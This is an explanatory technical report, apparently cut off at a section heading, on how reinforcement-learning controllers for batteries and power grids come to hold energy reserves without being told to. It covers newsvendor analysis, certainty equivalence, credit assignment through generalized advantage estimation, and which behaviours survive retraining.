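# Emergent and specified behaviour in trained control policies, and what survives retraining

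## What does it mean for a behaviour to be emergent or specified?

Reinforcement learning trains controllers by trial and error. A designer writes a formula that scores each moment of operation, and an algorithm adjusts the controller over many attempts until the accumulated score is high. Engineers use the method for robots, power grids, batteries and other systems in which a decision now changes what is possible later. The formula defines good performance but mostly leaves open how to achieve it, so trained controllers end up with behaviours that nobody specified. Operators may come to rely on such a behaviour, which may or may not reappear when someone trains a replacement controller.

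For example, a controller might decide every 15 minutes how fast a grid battery charges or discharges. Its score rises with revenue from energy sales and falls with each kilowatt-hour of demand that the battery was supposed to cover but didn't. The scoring formula doesn't specify how full the battery should be. Yet after training, the controller keeps more charge on days when the demand forecast is less certain. The extra charge is a reserve, which is energy kept unused so that it is available if the forecast is wrong.

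Nobody explicitly specified the reserve, but the penalty for unmet demand arguably encourages it. Whether a newly trained controller will also keep a reserve depends on how strongly the penalty does so.

### The parts of a trained controller

At each time step the controller observes a *state*. For the battery this includes its state of charge (the energy in it as a percentage of capacity), the price, the hour, the demand forecast and some measure of how far off that forecast may be. It then takes an *action*, here a rate of charging or discharging. The *policy* is the trained rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does. It is usually a neural network, and during training it typically gives a probability to each possible action, so that the controller tries different things. The *reward* is the number that comes back after the step. For the battery it could be

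$$r_t = p_t x_t - c\,u_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the energy sold, $p_t$ the price, $u_t$ the unmet demand and $c$ the penalty per kilowatt-hour.

Training tries to maximise the *return*, which is the discounted sum of rewards from now on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference between reward and return with a drone that provides wireless coverage. If the drone stays over a dense cluster of users, it collects a high reward now, but its battery is low and the mission may fail. Flying off to recharge lowers the immediate reward but can still give the higher return. Small changes in $\gamma$ have a large effect over many steps. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery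 Dispatch* (2026) shows that after 96 steps, the number of quarter-hours in a day, a reward keeps about 91% of its weight with a factor of 0.999 and about 38% with a factor of 0.99.

The *value function* is the return to be expected from a given state if the controller goes on following its policy. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of graduate lecture notes, writes it as a difference,

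$$A(s,a) = q(s,a) - v(s),$$

where $v(s)$ is the value of the state and $q(s,a)$ the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards. Suppose that on an uncertain evening the policy sells with probability 0.4 and holds with probability 0.6. Selling leads to an expected return of 37 and holding to 42. The value of the state is then 0.4 × 37 + 0.6 × 42 = 40, so selling has an advantage of −3 and holding of +2. Training will make holding more likely in that state, and it will do so although no term in the reward pays for holding.

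In practice, the algorithm has to estimate these numbers. Actor-critic methods train the policy (the actor) together with an estimate of the value function (the critic). First, the current policy runs for a while, usually in a simulator, and the algorithm records states, actions and rewards. It then estimates an advantage for each recorded action, commonly by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the critic's prediction errors over later steps. It shifts the policy towards actions with positive advantage, refits the critic, discards the records and repeats the process with new ones. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method used in much of the battery work below, also removes the incentive to move the policy far in one update because, as Lee explains, the records cover only states that the old policy visited, and the estimates are unreliable elsewhere.

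Vemula and Gajula (2026), in *Adaptive Reliability Reserves for Residential Battery Fleets*, trained PPO controllers for simulated home batteries in Houston. Each round collected 256 quarter-hour steps from each of 16 parallel simulations. A complete training, called a *run*, had 732 rounds, or about three million steps. The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the actions it tries.

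### Where a designer can name a behaviour

A behaviour is *specified* if the designer names it in the reward, the constraints or the set of permitted actions.

Behaviour is most often specified in the reward. Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, trained controllers for a simulated transmission network with one large storage unit. Their reward starts from 1 per step and subtracts, among other things, ten times the squared distance by which the state of charge lies outside the band from 40% to 60%. The deduction is 0.1 per step at 30% charge and 0.4 at 20%. They describe the term as an explicit incentive to retain storage flexibility, so a controller that keeps its storage half full under this reward is showing specified behaviour. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a suite of simulated power-system tasks, applies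 a squared penalty for missing a target charge level only at the end of an episode.

A constraint is a rule that must hold whatever the reward is, such as "never trade below 20% charge". Vemula and Gajula also tested a rule that overrides the learned policy and charges every affected battery towards 90% while a severe-weather alert is active. Constraints can also govern outcomes without specifying a reserve level, such as a yearly limit on the energy that a household goes without. Vemula and Gajula write down this limit but, instead of enforcing it, put a fixed price on unserved energy into the reward. This is common, and it makes unserved energy another cost that the policy can trade against income.

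The third place is the design of the actions, which determines what a policy can express. Often this design only reflects physics, as when a controller clips a charging command to what the battery can deliver. In Vemula and Gajula's controller, it also sets a minimum reserve target. Their policy outputs a power level and a reserve multiplier. The multiplier scales each home's typical need over five hours, and the software then keeps the resulting target between 10% and 90% of capacity. While the home is connected to the grid, the policy cannot choose a target below 10%, so holding some reserve is specified. The designers left open whether the multiplier rises with the risk of an outage. The policy receives five forecasts of that risk among its 39 inputs, but nothing specifies how it should use them. One controller can therefore have a specified reserve and a response to risk that is emergent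 or missing.

### Implied and incidental behaviour

*Emergent* behaviour is behaviour that the trained policy shows but that the designer did not name in any of these places. (The word is also used for abilities that appear when models grow and for patterns that form among many interacting agents, but not in this report.) The definition used here has precedent in robotics. *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use* (Nguyen and Choe, 2020) trained a simulated arm to drag an object to the bottom of an arena with a T-, L- or I-shaped tool, and reported behaviours "not directly encoded in the motor primitives or reward functions". The arm received rewards in stages for reaching the tool's handle, gripping it, touching the object with the tool and delivering the object. The reward therefore specified gripping the tool but not how to move it. With the I-shaped tool, which has no hook, the arm made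 a wide sweep in about 71% of its successful attempts and struck the object like a ball in another 11%.

Nguyen and Choe conclude that the tools and the situation largely necessitated these behaviours. That seems right for some behaviours and less so for others. A straight stick cannot hook anything, so the task required some compensating technique, but sweeping and striking both delivered the object. "Emergent" covers both behaviours that the task forces and those that merely happened to work, and the two must be distinguished when considering retraining.

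One way to separate them is to ask what it costs to do without the behaviour. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and $J^*$ for the best return any policy can get. The cost of lacking a behaviour $B$ is

$$c_B = J^* - \max_{\pi \text{ without } B} J(\pi).$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable shortfall from $J^*$. If $c_B$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, every acceptable policy must show $B$, and the behaviour is *implied*. If $c_B$ is zero, or smaller than $\varepsilon$, a policy can be acceptable without showing $B$, and the behaviour is *incidental*.

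The extra charge on uncertain days is implied if shortages are expensive enough and uncertain days common enough. A policy that sells down to the same level every day then loses return, either by running short when the forecast fails or by holding energy it could have sold. The best amount of extra charge follows from the ratio of these two costs, by a short formula. Now suppose the price is the same at two and at three in the morning, and the controller always charges at two. This habit is incidental, because charging at three would earn exactly as much, even though an operator could observe the habit every night for a year.

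This is why the division determines which behaviours must return after retraining. Unless a new run starts from the old weights, it learns only from the reward and the experience it collects. If it comes close enough to the best return, it must arrive at the implied behaviour again, but the charging hour can differ between runs.

By this definition, the same behaviour can be implied under one set of conditions and incidental under another, even when the reward formula is identical. If ignoring uncertainty costs 2 dollars on each uncertain day, the yearly cost is 200 dollars with a hundred such days and 20 dollars with ten. If training runs typically end up 50 dollars a year short of the best policy, the conditional reserve is implied in the first case and, for practical purposes, incidental in the second.

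The second is that an implied behaviour can fail to appear because the training run never got close to the best policy for the reward. Vemula and Gajula's experiments seem to include an example. In two runs they removed the operating reserve and left only the battery's physical limits, while the reward still charged 5 dollars per kilowatt-hour of demand left unserved in an outage (the retail price was 9 cents). In the evaluation year, those policies kept the batteries at 13% and 14% on average and covered the first five hours of only 65% and 40% of the simulated outages. Two runs with the same penalty and a fixed reserve covered 95% and 96%, and also had a higher modelled margin. Keeping the batteries fuller would probably have scored better under the same reward, but training did not find that policy. Two runs of one implementation are weak evidence, but they suggest that a controller won't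 necessarily learn a behaviour just because the reward implies it.

### Holding more, and holding more when uncertainty rises

So far "the reserve" has covered two behaviours that are easy to confuse. A controller can hold a large reserve all the time, or it can hold more when uncertainty rises and everything else in the state stays the same. The running example is the second behaviour. The first is simpler and protects against the same shortages, but it has the drawback of holding a large reserve on calm days too.

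An average state of charge does not show whether a controller holds more charge on uncertain days. If one day in four is uncertain, a controller that holds 50% every day has the same average as one that holds 40% on firm days and 80% on uncertain ones. The published figures for real training runs are mostly averages of this kind. One of Vemula and Gajula's runs with a penalty of 20 dollars averaged 98.7% charge over the evaluation year. That left almost no capacity to hold more on risky days, so its reserve was close to unconditional. Another run with the same penalty averaged 56.5% and moved about eleven times as much energy in and out of the batteries. Its average could come from a policy that follows the risk forecasts closely or from one that ignores them and trades on price.

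A reward can specify a reserve without linking it to how uncertain the forecast is. Hu and colleagues' reward uses the same band, 40% to 60%, every day, and it penalises additional charge above 60% however doubtful the forecast. Their policies also had little information about that uncertainty. The observation holds 187 numbers, including estimates of the load at each substation, but none for how wrong those estimates may be, and the estimates were exact during training. A policy cannot respond to uncertainty unless it can observe the uncertainty or something that varies with it.

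### Four kinds of retraining

Retraining means producing a new policy for the same job, and people use the word for at least four different things.

The mildest form of retraining changes only the random seed. Hu and colleagues trained five policies independently this way, and Vemula and Gajula ran five seeds at each of two penalties. Changing the seed does not affect the best possible return or which policies reach it, so any difference in behaviour comes from the randomness of training.

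In practice, most operators retrain on new data, for example by adding last year's prices and forecasts. This can change which behaviour is best. If forecasts have become more accurate, the best reserve is smaller, so a new controller that holds less has not lost anything.

A third kind of retraining changes the settings or the reward. A new learning rate or a larger network affects how close a run gets to the best return, whereas a new penalty or discount factor changes the return that training tries to maximise, and therefore which behaviours it implies. Vemula and Gajula had to train afresh for a similar reason, after correcting errors in the reward, the information available to the policy and the simulated physics.

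Finally, training can continue from the old weights. The new policy then starts with all the old behaviours, including incidental ones, and may keep some of them only because the reward doesn't discourage them. When the other three kinds of retraining start from scratch, the new policy doesn't inherit behaviours this way.

A routine yearly update can easily combine fresh data, a different seed and an adjusted setting. If the reserve on uncertain days then disappears, we can't tell from the update alone which change removed it.

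## Why can a reward that never mentions reserves produce them?

The battery misses sales if it holds too much charge and incurs penalties if it holds too little. Its reward counts both losses, so the trade-off between them determines how much charge is worth keeping, whether or not the designer thought about reserves.

### A single evening

The simplest version has one decision and one uncertain outcome. Operations researchers call it the newsvendor problem, after a vendor who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. Suppose that the forecast of tonight's demand is right on average but misses by an error $e$, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The controller keeps $r$ units more than the forecast requires. Each reserved unit costs $c$, and each unit of shortage costs $p$. (These are the usual letters for this problem.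 In the reward formula of the previous section, $p_t$ was the energy price and $c$ the penalty.) The expected cost is

$$C(r) = c\,r + p\,\mathbb{E}\left[(e-r)^+\right],$$

where $(e-r)^+$ is the shortage, equal to $e-r$ when that is positive and to zero otherwise.

Now add one more small unit of reserve. It costs $c$ for certain, and it saves $p$ only if the error turns out larger than $r$. Adding it pays as long as $p \cdot P(e>r)$ is larger than $c$, so the best reserve lies where the two are equal:

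$$P(e > r^*) = \frac{c}{p}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r^* = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{c}{p}\right).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $c=1$ and $p=20$, the best policy accepts a shortage on 5% of evenings. Since 95% of normally distributed errors lie below 1.645 standard deviations, the best reserve is about 16 units when $\sigma$ is 10 and 33 units when $\sigma$ is 20. The reserve doubles when the uncertainty doubles, although nothing in the cost specifies this.

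The reserve grows as errors widen because a shortage lowers the reward more than a surplus of the same size. Each surplus unit loses $c$. Each missing unit loses $p$ but saves the $c$ that the controller would have spent on it, so the net loss is $p-c$. In the example, these losses are 1 for a surplus unit and 19 for a missing one. Wider errors make large misses more common in both directions, so it is worth accepting the smaller loss more often to avoid the larger one.

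| Shortage cost $p$ (with $c=1$) | Best reserve in standard deviations | Reserve at $\sigma=10$ | Reserve at $\sigma=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.43 | −4 | −9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 8 | 17 |
| 20 | 1.645 | 16 | 33 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 23 | 47 |

At $p=2c$, a unit too many costs the same as a unit too few, so the best plan is to aim exactly at the forecast, however unreliable it is. When $p$ is lower, the best plan is to aim below the forecast, and further below it as uncertainty rises. A penalty for shortages therefore produces a reserve only if it exceeds twice the cost of reserving. Above that threshold, raising the penalty fivefold, from 20 to 100, increases the reserve by only about 40%.

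None of this depends much on the errors being normally distributed. For any distribution of errors, the best reserve is the level that the error exceeds with probability $c/p$.

The battery's reward contains no explicit $c$, but the prices imply one. Suppose energy sells for 30 cents per kilowatt-hour this evening and 10 cents tomorrow, and unmet demand costs $4 per kilowatt-hour. Keeping a kilowatt-hour loses 20 cents if the controller doesn't need it and gains $3.70 if it does, which is the penalty avoided minus the sale given up. Keeping it therefore pays if the chance of needing it is above roughly 5%, the same ratio as in the worked example. The implied reserve also changes with market prices. If this evening's price rises to 50 cents while the penalty and the forecast stay the same, the threshold rises to about 10% and the best reserve at $\sigma=10$ falls from 16 units to 13.

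### When uncertainty makes no difference

Suppose instead that the designer penalises the squared gap between supply and demand, so that surplus and shortage count alike. The expected cost is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(e-r)^2\right] = r^2 + \sigma^2.$$

Uncertainty still makes the evening more expensive, but the controller cannot change $\sigma^2$, and the best reserve is zero whatever its value.

The same thing happens over many periods if the system is linear and the noise simply adds to the state. Let the state follow $x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t$, where $u_t$ is the action and $w_t$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and let each step cost $q x_t^2 + \rho u_t^2$. Assume for the moment that the lowest possible cost from the next step onwards has the form $k x^2$ plus a constant. The action then has to minimise

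$$\rho u^2 + k\,\mathbb{E}\left[(ax+bu+w)^2\right] = \rho u^2 + k(ax+bu)^2 + k\sigma^2.$$

The noise appears only in the last term, which doesn't contain $u$, so the best action is $u^* = -\frac{kab}{\rho + kb^2}\,x$, the same as it would be without noise. Substituting this action into the cost gives another multiple of $x^2$ plus a constant, so the assumption also holds one step earlier and, by repeating the argument, at every step back to the first. The controller can therefore replace each uncertain quantity with its mean without increasing the expected cost. Economists and control engineers call this certainty equivalence, after work by Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957).

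Batteries violate the assumptions in two ways. A battery cannot go below empty, so its dynamics have a hard limit, and a shortage is usually much worse than a surplus of the same size. A designer who replaces a one-sided shortage penalty with a symmetric squared error, perhaps because it trains more smoothly, may remove the reason to hold a reserve. Squaring only the shortage avoids this problem.

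Economists draw the same distinction in household saving. People often save more when their future income is less certain, and the textbook explanation, precautionary saving, depends on how the value of an extra dollar changes with wealth. Suppose one household will spend 100 next year, and another will spend either 50 or 150 with equal probability. If the value of an extra dollar is one divided by spending (logarithmic utility), a saved dollar is worth 0.010 to the first household and an average of 0.0133 to the second, a third more, so the second should save more today. If the value of an extra dollar instead falls in a straight line as spending rises (quadratic utility), the average of its values at 50 and 150 equals its value at 100, and the risk doesn't affect saving.

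In the first case, stored energy is valuable because it may prevent a penalty later. In the newsvendor problem, the last unit of a reserve $r$ is worth $p\,[1-\Phi(r/\sigma)]$, the penalty $p$ times the chance of needing that unit. With $r=16.4$ and $\sigma=10$, the last unit is worth 1, equal to its cost. If $\sigma$ rises to 20 and the reserve doesn't change, the last unit is worth about 4, so the controller should add more.

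### Storage over many periods

A real battery operates over many evenings. Energy it keeps tonight can cover a shortage at any later hour or be sold tomorrow, and the battery may be able to recharge before that energy is needed. The value of a stored unit is the expected saving over all these possibilities, which is the slope of the previous section's value function with respect to state of charge. The best policy discharges when a unit is worth more now than in storage, and charges when a unit costs less than its stored value.

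*How Uncertainty Shapes Electricity Storage Decisions* (Keske, Steffen and Parsons, 2026) works this out for a simplified grid. Demand is a constant 150 MW. Renewable plants supply 100 MW on average, but their output fluctuates randomly. One generator meets the first 60 MW of the remainder, called net load, at $40 per megawatt-hour, and a peaking plant meets the next 40 MW at $80. For about 12 hours a year, net load exceeds 100 MW, and customers lose power at a cost of $18,000 per megawatt-hour unless the battery covers the gap. The battery can deliver 8 MW for eight hours, with a round-trip efficiency of 90%. The objective counts generation costs and lost load but has no term for the battery's state of charge.

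Keske and colleagues computed the optimal policy by dynamic programming rather than training a controller. Dynamic programming works out the value of every combination of net load and charge, so their results show what the costs imply and don't depend on how close a learning algorithm came to the optimum.

Energy costs $80 per megawatt-hour whenever net load is between 60 and 100 MW, but the optimal policy discharges the battery near 60 MW and charges it at full power between 90 and 100 MW. Near 60 MW, net load will probably fall back soon, and the battery can then refill from the cheaper generator. In the higher range, the battery charges from the most expensive plant on the grid, at about $88 per usable megawatt-hour after losses. Net load will probably fall back from there too, but it may pass 100 MW first. Because the price is the same in both states, only the risk of a shortage above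 100 MW can explain the difference.

The battery neither charges nor discharges when a stored megawatt-hour is worth between $80 and $88, which is too much to justify using it but too little to justify buying more. This range results mostly from energy losses, so holding charge is not necessarily a sign of caution. When Keske and colleagues raise the efficiency to 99%, the range shrinks to between $80 and $81.

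The newsvendor ratio reappears when they enlarge the battery to 400 MWh. At a net load of 99 MW, the optimal policy stops charging at about 120 MWh. Their explanation is that charging pays as long as the chance of a shortage large enough to use the next unit is above $88 divided by $18,000, or about 0.5%. This rough calculation treats unused energy as wasted. The battery could use that energy later in place of $40 generation, so the true threshold is probably nearer half as high.

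However, net load reflects both how close the grid is to its limit and how uncertain the next hours are. Two other comparisons in the paper isolate the uncertainty better. One compares the policy with a controller that has the same costs and battery but perfect foresight. After a simulated shortage ends, net load stays high for a while, and the policy without foresight recharges in case of another. The second controller doesn't take this precaution, because its perfect foresight rules out another shortage.

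The other comparison changes how long unusual weather lasts. Keske and colleagues keep the long-run distribution of renewable output the same but let a deviation take 14 days to fade instead of two. The 400 MWh battery then fills up completely ahead of scarcity. MIT's short summary, also titled *How Uncertainty Shapes Electricity Storage Decisions* (2026), adds that the battery trades less between the two generators and holds its charge more often. The standard deviation of output is the same in both cases, so $\sigma$ alone is too crude a measure for storage. Storage decisions depend on how much energy one bad spell can take in total, which in turn depends on whether deviations persist.

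Uncertainty can also make it optimal to store less energy. When net load approaches zero, renewable output may soon exceed demand, and a full battery couldn't store the free energy. The optimal policy discharges up to 14 MWh to make room, or up to 100 MWh in the larger battery when spells last two weeks. Discharging early costs about $4 per megawatt-hour if no surplus comes and saves about $40 if one does. Holding extra charge on uncertain days is optimal only when shortage is the more expensive risk.

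The right reserve also depends on how much energy other batteries hold. In a version with a two-hour and a 25-hour battery, the small one filled up as scarcity approached while the large one stayed around 40% full, which was already plenty of energy. When the large battery was nearly empty, the energy in the small one became more valuable.

All these results come from a hypothetical grid with no daily cycle, which Keske and colleagues chose to isolate unpredictable variation. On a grid with a regular evening peak, much of a battery's behaviour would be a response to that peak, and it would be harder to see how much was precautionary.

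### What trained controllers have done

Dynamic programming of this kind works only when there are few enough possible states to list. For larger problems, engineers train a policy, and training may not find the reserve that the costs imply.

One of the clearer positive cases involves power stations instead of batteries. In unit commitment, an operator decides which stations to run in each half-hour of the next day. Stations cost money to start and have to stay on or off for a minimum time, so an operator who commits too few cannot easily cover an unexpected shortfall. Operators usually guard against this with an explicit reserve requirement. The doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning and Tree Search Methods for the Unit Commitment Problem* (de Mars, 2022) left that requirement out and used a reward equal to minus the cost of fuel, start-ups and lost load, with lost load priced at $10,000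 per megawatt-hour.

De Mars took 806 days of British demand and output from one wind farm, set aside 20 days for testing, and used the rest for training. Random forecast errors made each simulated day different. De Mars used PPO to train a separate policy for each size of system. In use, the policy proposed promising combinations of stations, and a search compared their average costs over the next two hours under many sampled forecast errors. De Mars then tested each finished schedule on 1,000 scenarios of demand and wind. The benchmark was a conventional optimiser with a reserve of four standard deviations of the forecast error. The table gives the probability of lost load in a half-hour.

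| Generators | Policy with search | Four-standard-deviation reserve | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.128% | 0.180% | 4.045% |
| 20 | 0.107% | 0.244% | 1.097% |
| 30 | 0.142% | 0.291% | 1.020% |

The policy with search had fewer shortages than the explicit rule and cost between 0.3% and 0.9% less. On an example day with 20 generators, it also kept larger margins late in the day, when forecast errors can be larger. De Mars interprets this as a reserve that varies with the uncertainty. This pattern is similar to the behaviour in the running example.

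It is less clear that the policy *learned* the reserve. The search samples forecast errors and adds up the cost of lost load, so it could build a margin even if the policy's proposals took no account of risk. With five generators, where a full search was feasible, search without a policy had about the same probability of lost load as search with one (0.074% against 0.077%). The policy does seem to have contributed something, since the unguided search ran with thinner margins on one example day. But the policy did badly without search, and with ten generators its schedules cost more than twice as much as the benchmark's. The figures also compare methods rather than seeds, so they don't show how much the late-day margin would vary between training runs.

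De Mars trained the policy on a logarithm of the cost, which may have weakened the policy's own reserve. The logarithm was meant to keep rare, very large penalties from making the policy overly conservative. It shrinks large losses more than small ones, so the policy trained under a milder shortage penalty than the $10,000 in the cost function, and that milder penalty presumably justified a smaller reserve.

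Retailers face the original newsvendor problem, and their safety stock is the equivalent of the battery's reserve. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) trained ordering policies at Amazon on several classic inventory problems. The policies were given each product's past demand but not the distribution behind it. They matched or beat established methods and reproduced many properties that theorists had derived for optimal policies. Such properties typically describe how orders depend on the state. For example, a shop with more stock should order less.

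That is good evidence that training can recover structure from costs alone, although a policy that responds correctly to stock levels may still respond incorrectly to uncertainty. The algorithm Maggiar and colleagues used also had an advantage over PPO. It differentiates through a simulation of the inventory, so it can calculate directly how each order changes later costs, which PPO has to estimate by trial and error. Even so, they also build known properties into the network, and report in one example with realistic demand that this can make the policy more robust on new data.

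*DeepStock* (2026), a paper on Alibaba's inventory system, gives a less favourable account of unaided training. It describes the record of deep reinforcement learning in inventory control as mixed and says that off-the-shelf methods produce actions that are hard to interpret. It therefore builds ideas from inventory theory into the policy, including the base stock, a target level that each order refills stock to. As of October 2025, the algorithm managed replenishment for all products in Alibaba's own consumer sales. This large deployment therefore succeeded with part of its stock-keeping behaviour specified.

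Training can also fail to teach a behaviour that is easier to learn than keeping a reserve. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* tested an actor-critic method on a commercial battery with solar panels and a tariff that varies by time of day. An optimiser with perfect foresight cut the yearly bill by €7,734, or 24.6%, mainly by moving energy from cheap hours to expensive ones. The trained controller's reward was aligned with the same cost, but the controller cycled the battery unnecessarily, mistimed its charging and ended the year with a higher bill than a site with no battery. Cheap and expensive hours recur on a timetable, so the controller had far more chances to learn from them than it would have from rare shortages.

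### What has to hold for a reserve to emerge

The theory and these cases suggest four conditions for a policy to learn to hold reserves: a shortage reduces the reward sufficiently more than a surplus does, the policy can observe a sign of uncertainty, it has an action that can hold reserve, and shortages occur during training.

Many battery rewards include little or no penalty for running out of charge. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Arbitrage of Energy Storage in Electricity Markets with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a battery with PPO to trade at real-time prices from PJM, a large American electricity market. The reward was trading profit minus the cost of battery wear, so an empty battery costs its owner only a missed sale. A policy might still keep some charge for a possible price spike, but the reward gives it no incentive to protect anyone's electricity supply.

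*Does Explicit Prediction Matter in Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Energy Management?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a small local grid that buys any missing energy from the utility at the hourly price, so a shortfall again costs only the price of the energy. The controller learned to charge the battery at low prices and discharge it at high ones, although the reward had no term for doing so. The reward also includes a battery-wear penalty of 0.013 per kilowatt-hour below half charge and 0.005 above it. If an operator found this battery more than half full most of the time, that difference in penalty could be the whole explanation.

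A controller needs an observable sign of uncertainty to vary its reserve with that uncertainty. In the newsvendor example with $c=1$ and $p=20$, suppose that $\sigma$ is 10 on half of the days and 20 on the others. A controller that can't tell these days apart does best to hold about 26 units every day, instead of 16 when $\sigma$ is 10 and 33 when it is 20, so it has a reserve that doesn't vary with the uncertainty. The sign can be indirect. De Mars's policy had no access to the forecast errors or their size, but it did observe the time of day, and late hours were less certain. For the Amazon policies, a product's own demand history can serve as the sign.

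The available actions must also allow the policy to hold a reserve. Xu and colleagues' controller chooses among full charging, full discharging and standing idle, so it can keep energy back, but only in steps of about a quarter of the battery's capacity. In unit commitment, the reserve comes from running an extra station, and de Mars's stations range from 55 to 455 MW. Vemula and Gajula's home-battery policy can set a reserve target directly through its multiplier. When that target is above the stored energy, charging towards it overrides the power level the policy proposed. Hardware also limits what a reserve can do. In the MIT model, an 8 MW battery cannot prevent a blackout at a net load of 110 MW, however full it is.

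Finally, the controller has to meet shortages while it is training. If the simulated forecasts are always exact, holding a reserve never increases the reward, and the policy will learn to do without one. Realistic errors may still not be enough, because expensive shortages are usually rare. In the model of Keske and colleagues, net load exceeds the generators' capacity in 0.13% of hours. A batch of 4,096 hourly steps, the size of one of Vemula and Gajula's training rounds, would contain five or six such hours on average, but they come in clusters, so many batches would contain none. The problem also gets worse as the policy improves, since a good reserve prevents most of the shortages that would show why it is needed. De Mars's policies met shortages often. A simulated day ended at the first one, and even late in training the average day lasted only about 42 of its 48 half-hours. The policy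 could learn from these shortages to hold more reserve only if the algorithm connected each penalty to the decisions that had led to it, some of them hours earlier.

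## How does a shortage hours later change the decision made now?

When the battery sells energy, the revenue arrives in the same time step. Usually the forecast is good enough that no shortage follows. If the sale does cause one, the penalty arrives hours later, after the controller has made many other decisions that could also have contributed. The algorithm has to work out which earlier actions led to a reward or penalty, which researchers call the *credit-assignment problem*.

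Suppose that on an uncertain evening the battery's controller can sell one more kilowatt-hour for 10 cents. If it holds the energy, the battery will cover the night's demand. If it sells, there is an 8% chance that the battery will be one kilowatt-hour short five hours later, at a penalty of $4. The expected penalty is 32 cents, or 30 cents after discounting, so selling is 20 cents worse than holding, ignoring what the stored energy would earn tomorrow. But 92 of every 100 such sales earn 10 cents and lead to no penalty, so selling seems better in most of the cases the controller experiences.

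### Adding up prediction errors

The usual solution in PPO is generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, tested mainly on simulated walking robots. It starts from the critic's prediction error at each step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate of the value function. Before the step, the critic predicts a return of $V(s_t)$. After it, the algorithm has an actual reward and a new prediction for the remaining time. If the two together exceed the old prediction, the step went better than expected and $\delta_t$ is positive. GAE adds this error to the later ones, with shrinking weights:

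$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ only $\delta_t$ remains, so the estimate uses one actual reward and relies on the critic for everything afterwards. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving the discounted sum of actual rewards minus $V(s_t)$. Values in between mix actual rewards with predictions.

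Although $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ appear as a product, only $\gamma$ can change which policy is best. If the shortage came 24 hours after the sale and $\gamma$ were 0.98, the expected penalty would shrink from 32 cents to 5, and selling would be the best action even for a perfect learner. Changing $\lambda$ only affects how the algorithm estimates advantages.

The table shows the weight of a later prediction error for quarter-hour steps and $\gamma=0.997$. Vemula and Gajula used these settings with $\lambda=0.95$.

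| Delay | Steps | $\lambda=0.95$ | $\lambda=0.99$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 hours | 20 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 12 hours | 48 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 24 hours | 96 | 0.005 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

If an untrained critic predicts zero everywhere, its prediction errors equal the rewards. With $\lambda=0.95$, selling adds 10 cents immediately, and the shortage five hours later subtracts an average of 0.34 × 32 = 11 cents. These almost cancel, so training barely favours either action. If the shortage comes after 24 hours instead, it subtracts only 0.2 cents. Selling then looks almost 10 cents better than holding, although it is actually 14 cents worse.

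The weights depend on the number of steps rather than hours. As a rule of thumb, Schulman and colleagues treat errors much more than $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps away as lost. That is about 19 steps here, or just under five hours. With one-minute steps, the same settings would reach only 19 minutes ahead. Their robots made a decision every hundredth of a second, and the settings that worked best for two-legged walking reached between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds ahead. A default such as $\lambda=0.95$ can therefore work well for a robot but not look nearly far enough ahead for a battery that must prepare for tomorrow morning.

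### Crediting the penalty through the critic

At long delays, the penalty has to affect the decision through the critic. Suppose that a trained critic predicts a return of $2.00 before the sale and $1.70 after it, because a shortage is now more likely. Ignoring one step of discounting, the prediction error is

$$\delta_t = 0.10 + 1.70 - 2.00 = -0.20.$$

This error is available immediately, and it is the same on the 92 nights without a shortage as on the eight with one. If an untrained critic predicts the same return before and after the sale, the error is +0.10, which reinforces selling.

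With an exact critic, GAE is unbiased at any $\lambda$, because the later errors average out to zero regardless of their weight. Suppose the risk resolves after exactly five hours. If there is no shortage, the predicted return recovers by 32 cents, so the error at that step is +0.32. If there is a shortage, the error is −4 + 0.32 = −3.68. Weighted by their probabilities of 92% and 8%, these errors cancel.

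Schulman and colleagues describe this with a *response function*, which gives the effect of an action on the expected reward at each later step. For the sale, the response is +0.10 immediately and −0.32 after 20 steps. If we replace the rewards with the prediction errors of an exact critic, the response is −0.20 immediately and zero afterwards.

The same argument shows that GAE cannot create an incentive to hold reserve and can only transmit one that the reward already contains. A prediction error is the original reward plus $\gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Over a whole sequence of steps, the added terms cancel except for the initial $-V(s_t)$, which is the same whatever the controller does next. As Schulman and colleagues note, earlier work on reward shaping proved that additions of this form leave the best policy unchanged. If the reward contained no penalty for shortages, an exact critic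 wouldn't predict one, and no choice of $\lambda$ would produce a reserve against them.

### How the critic learns about shortages

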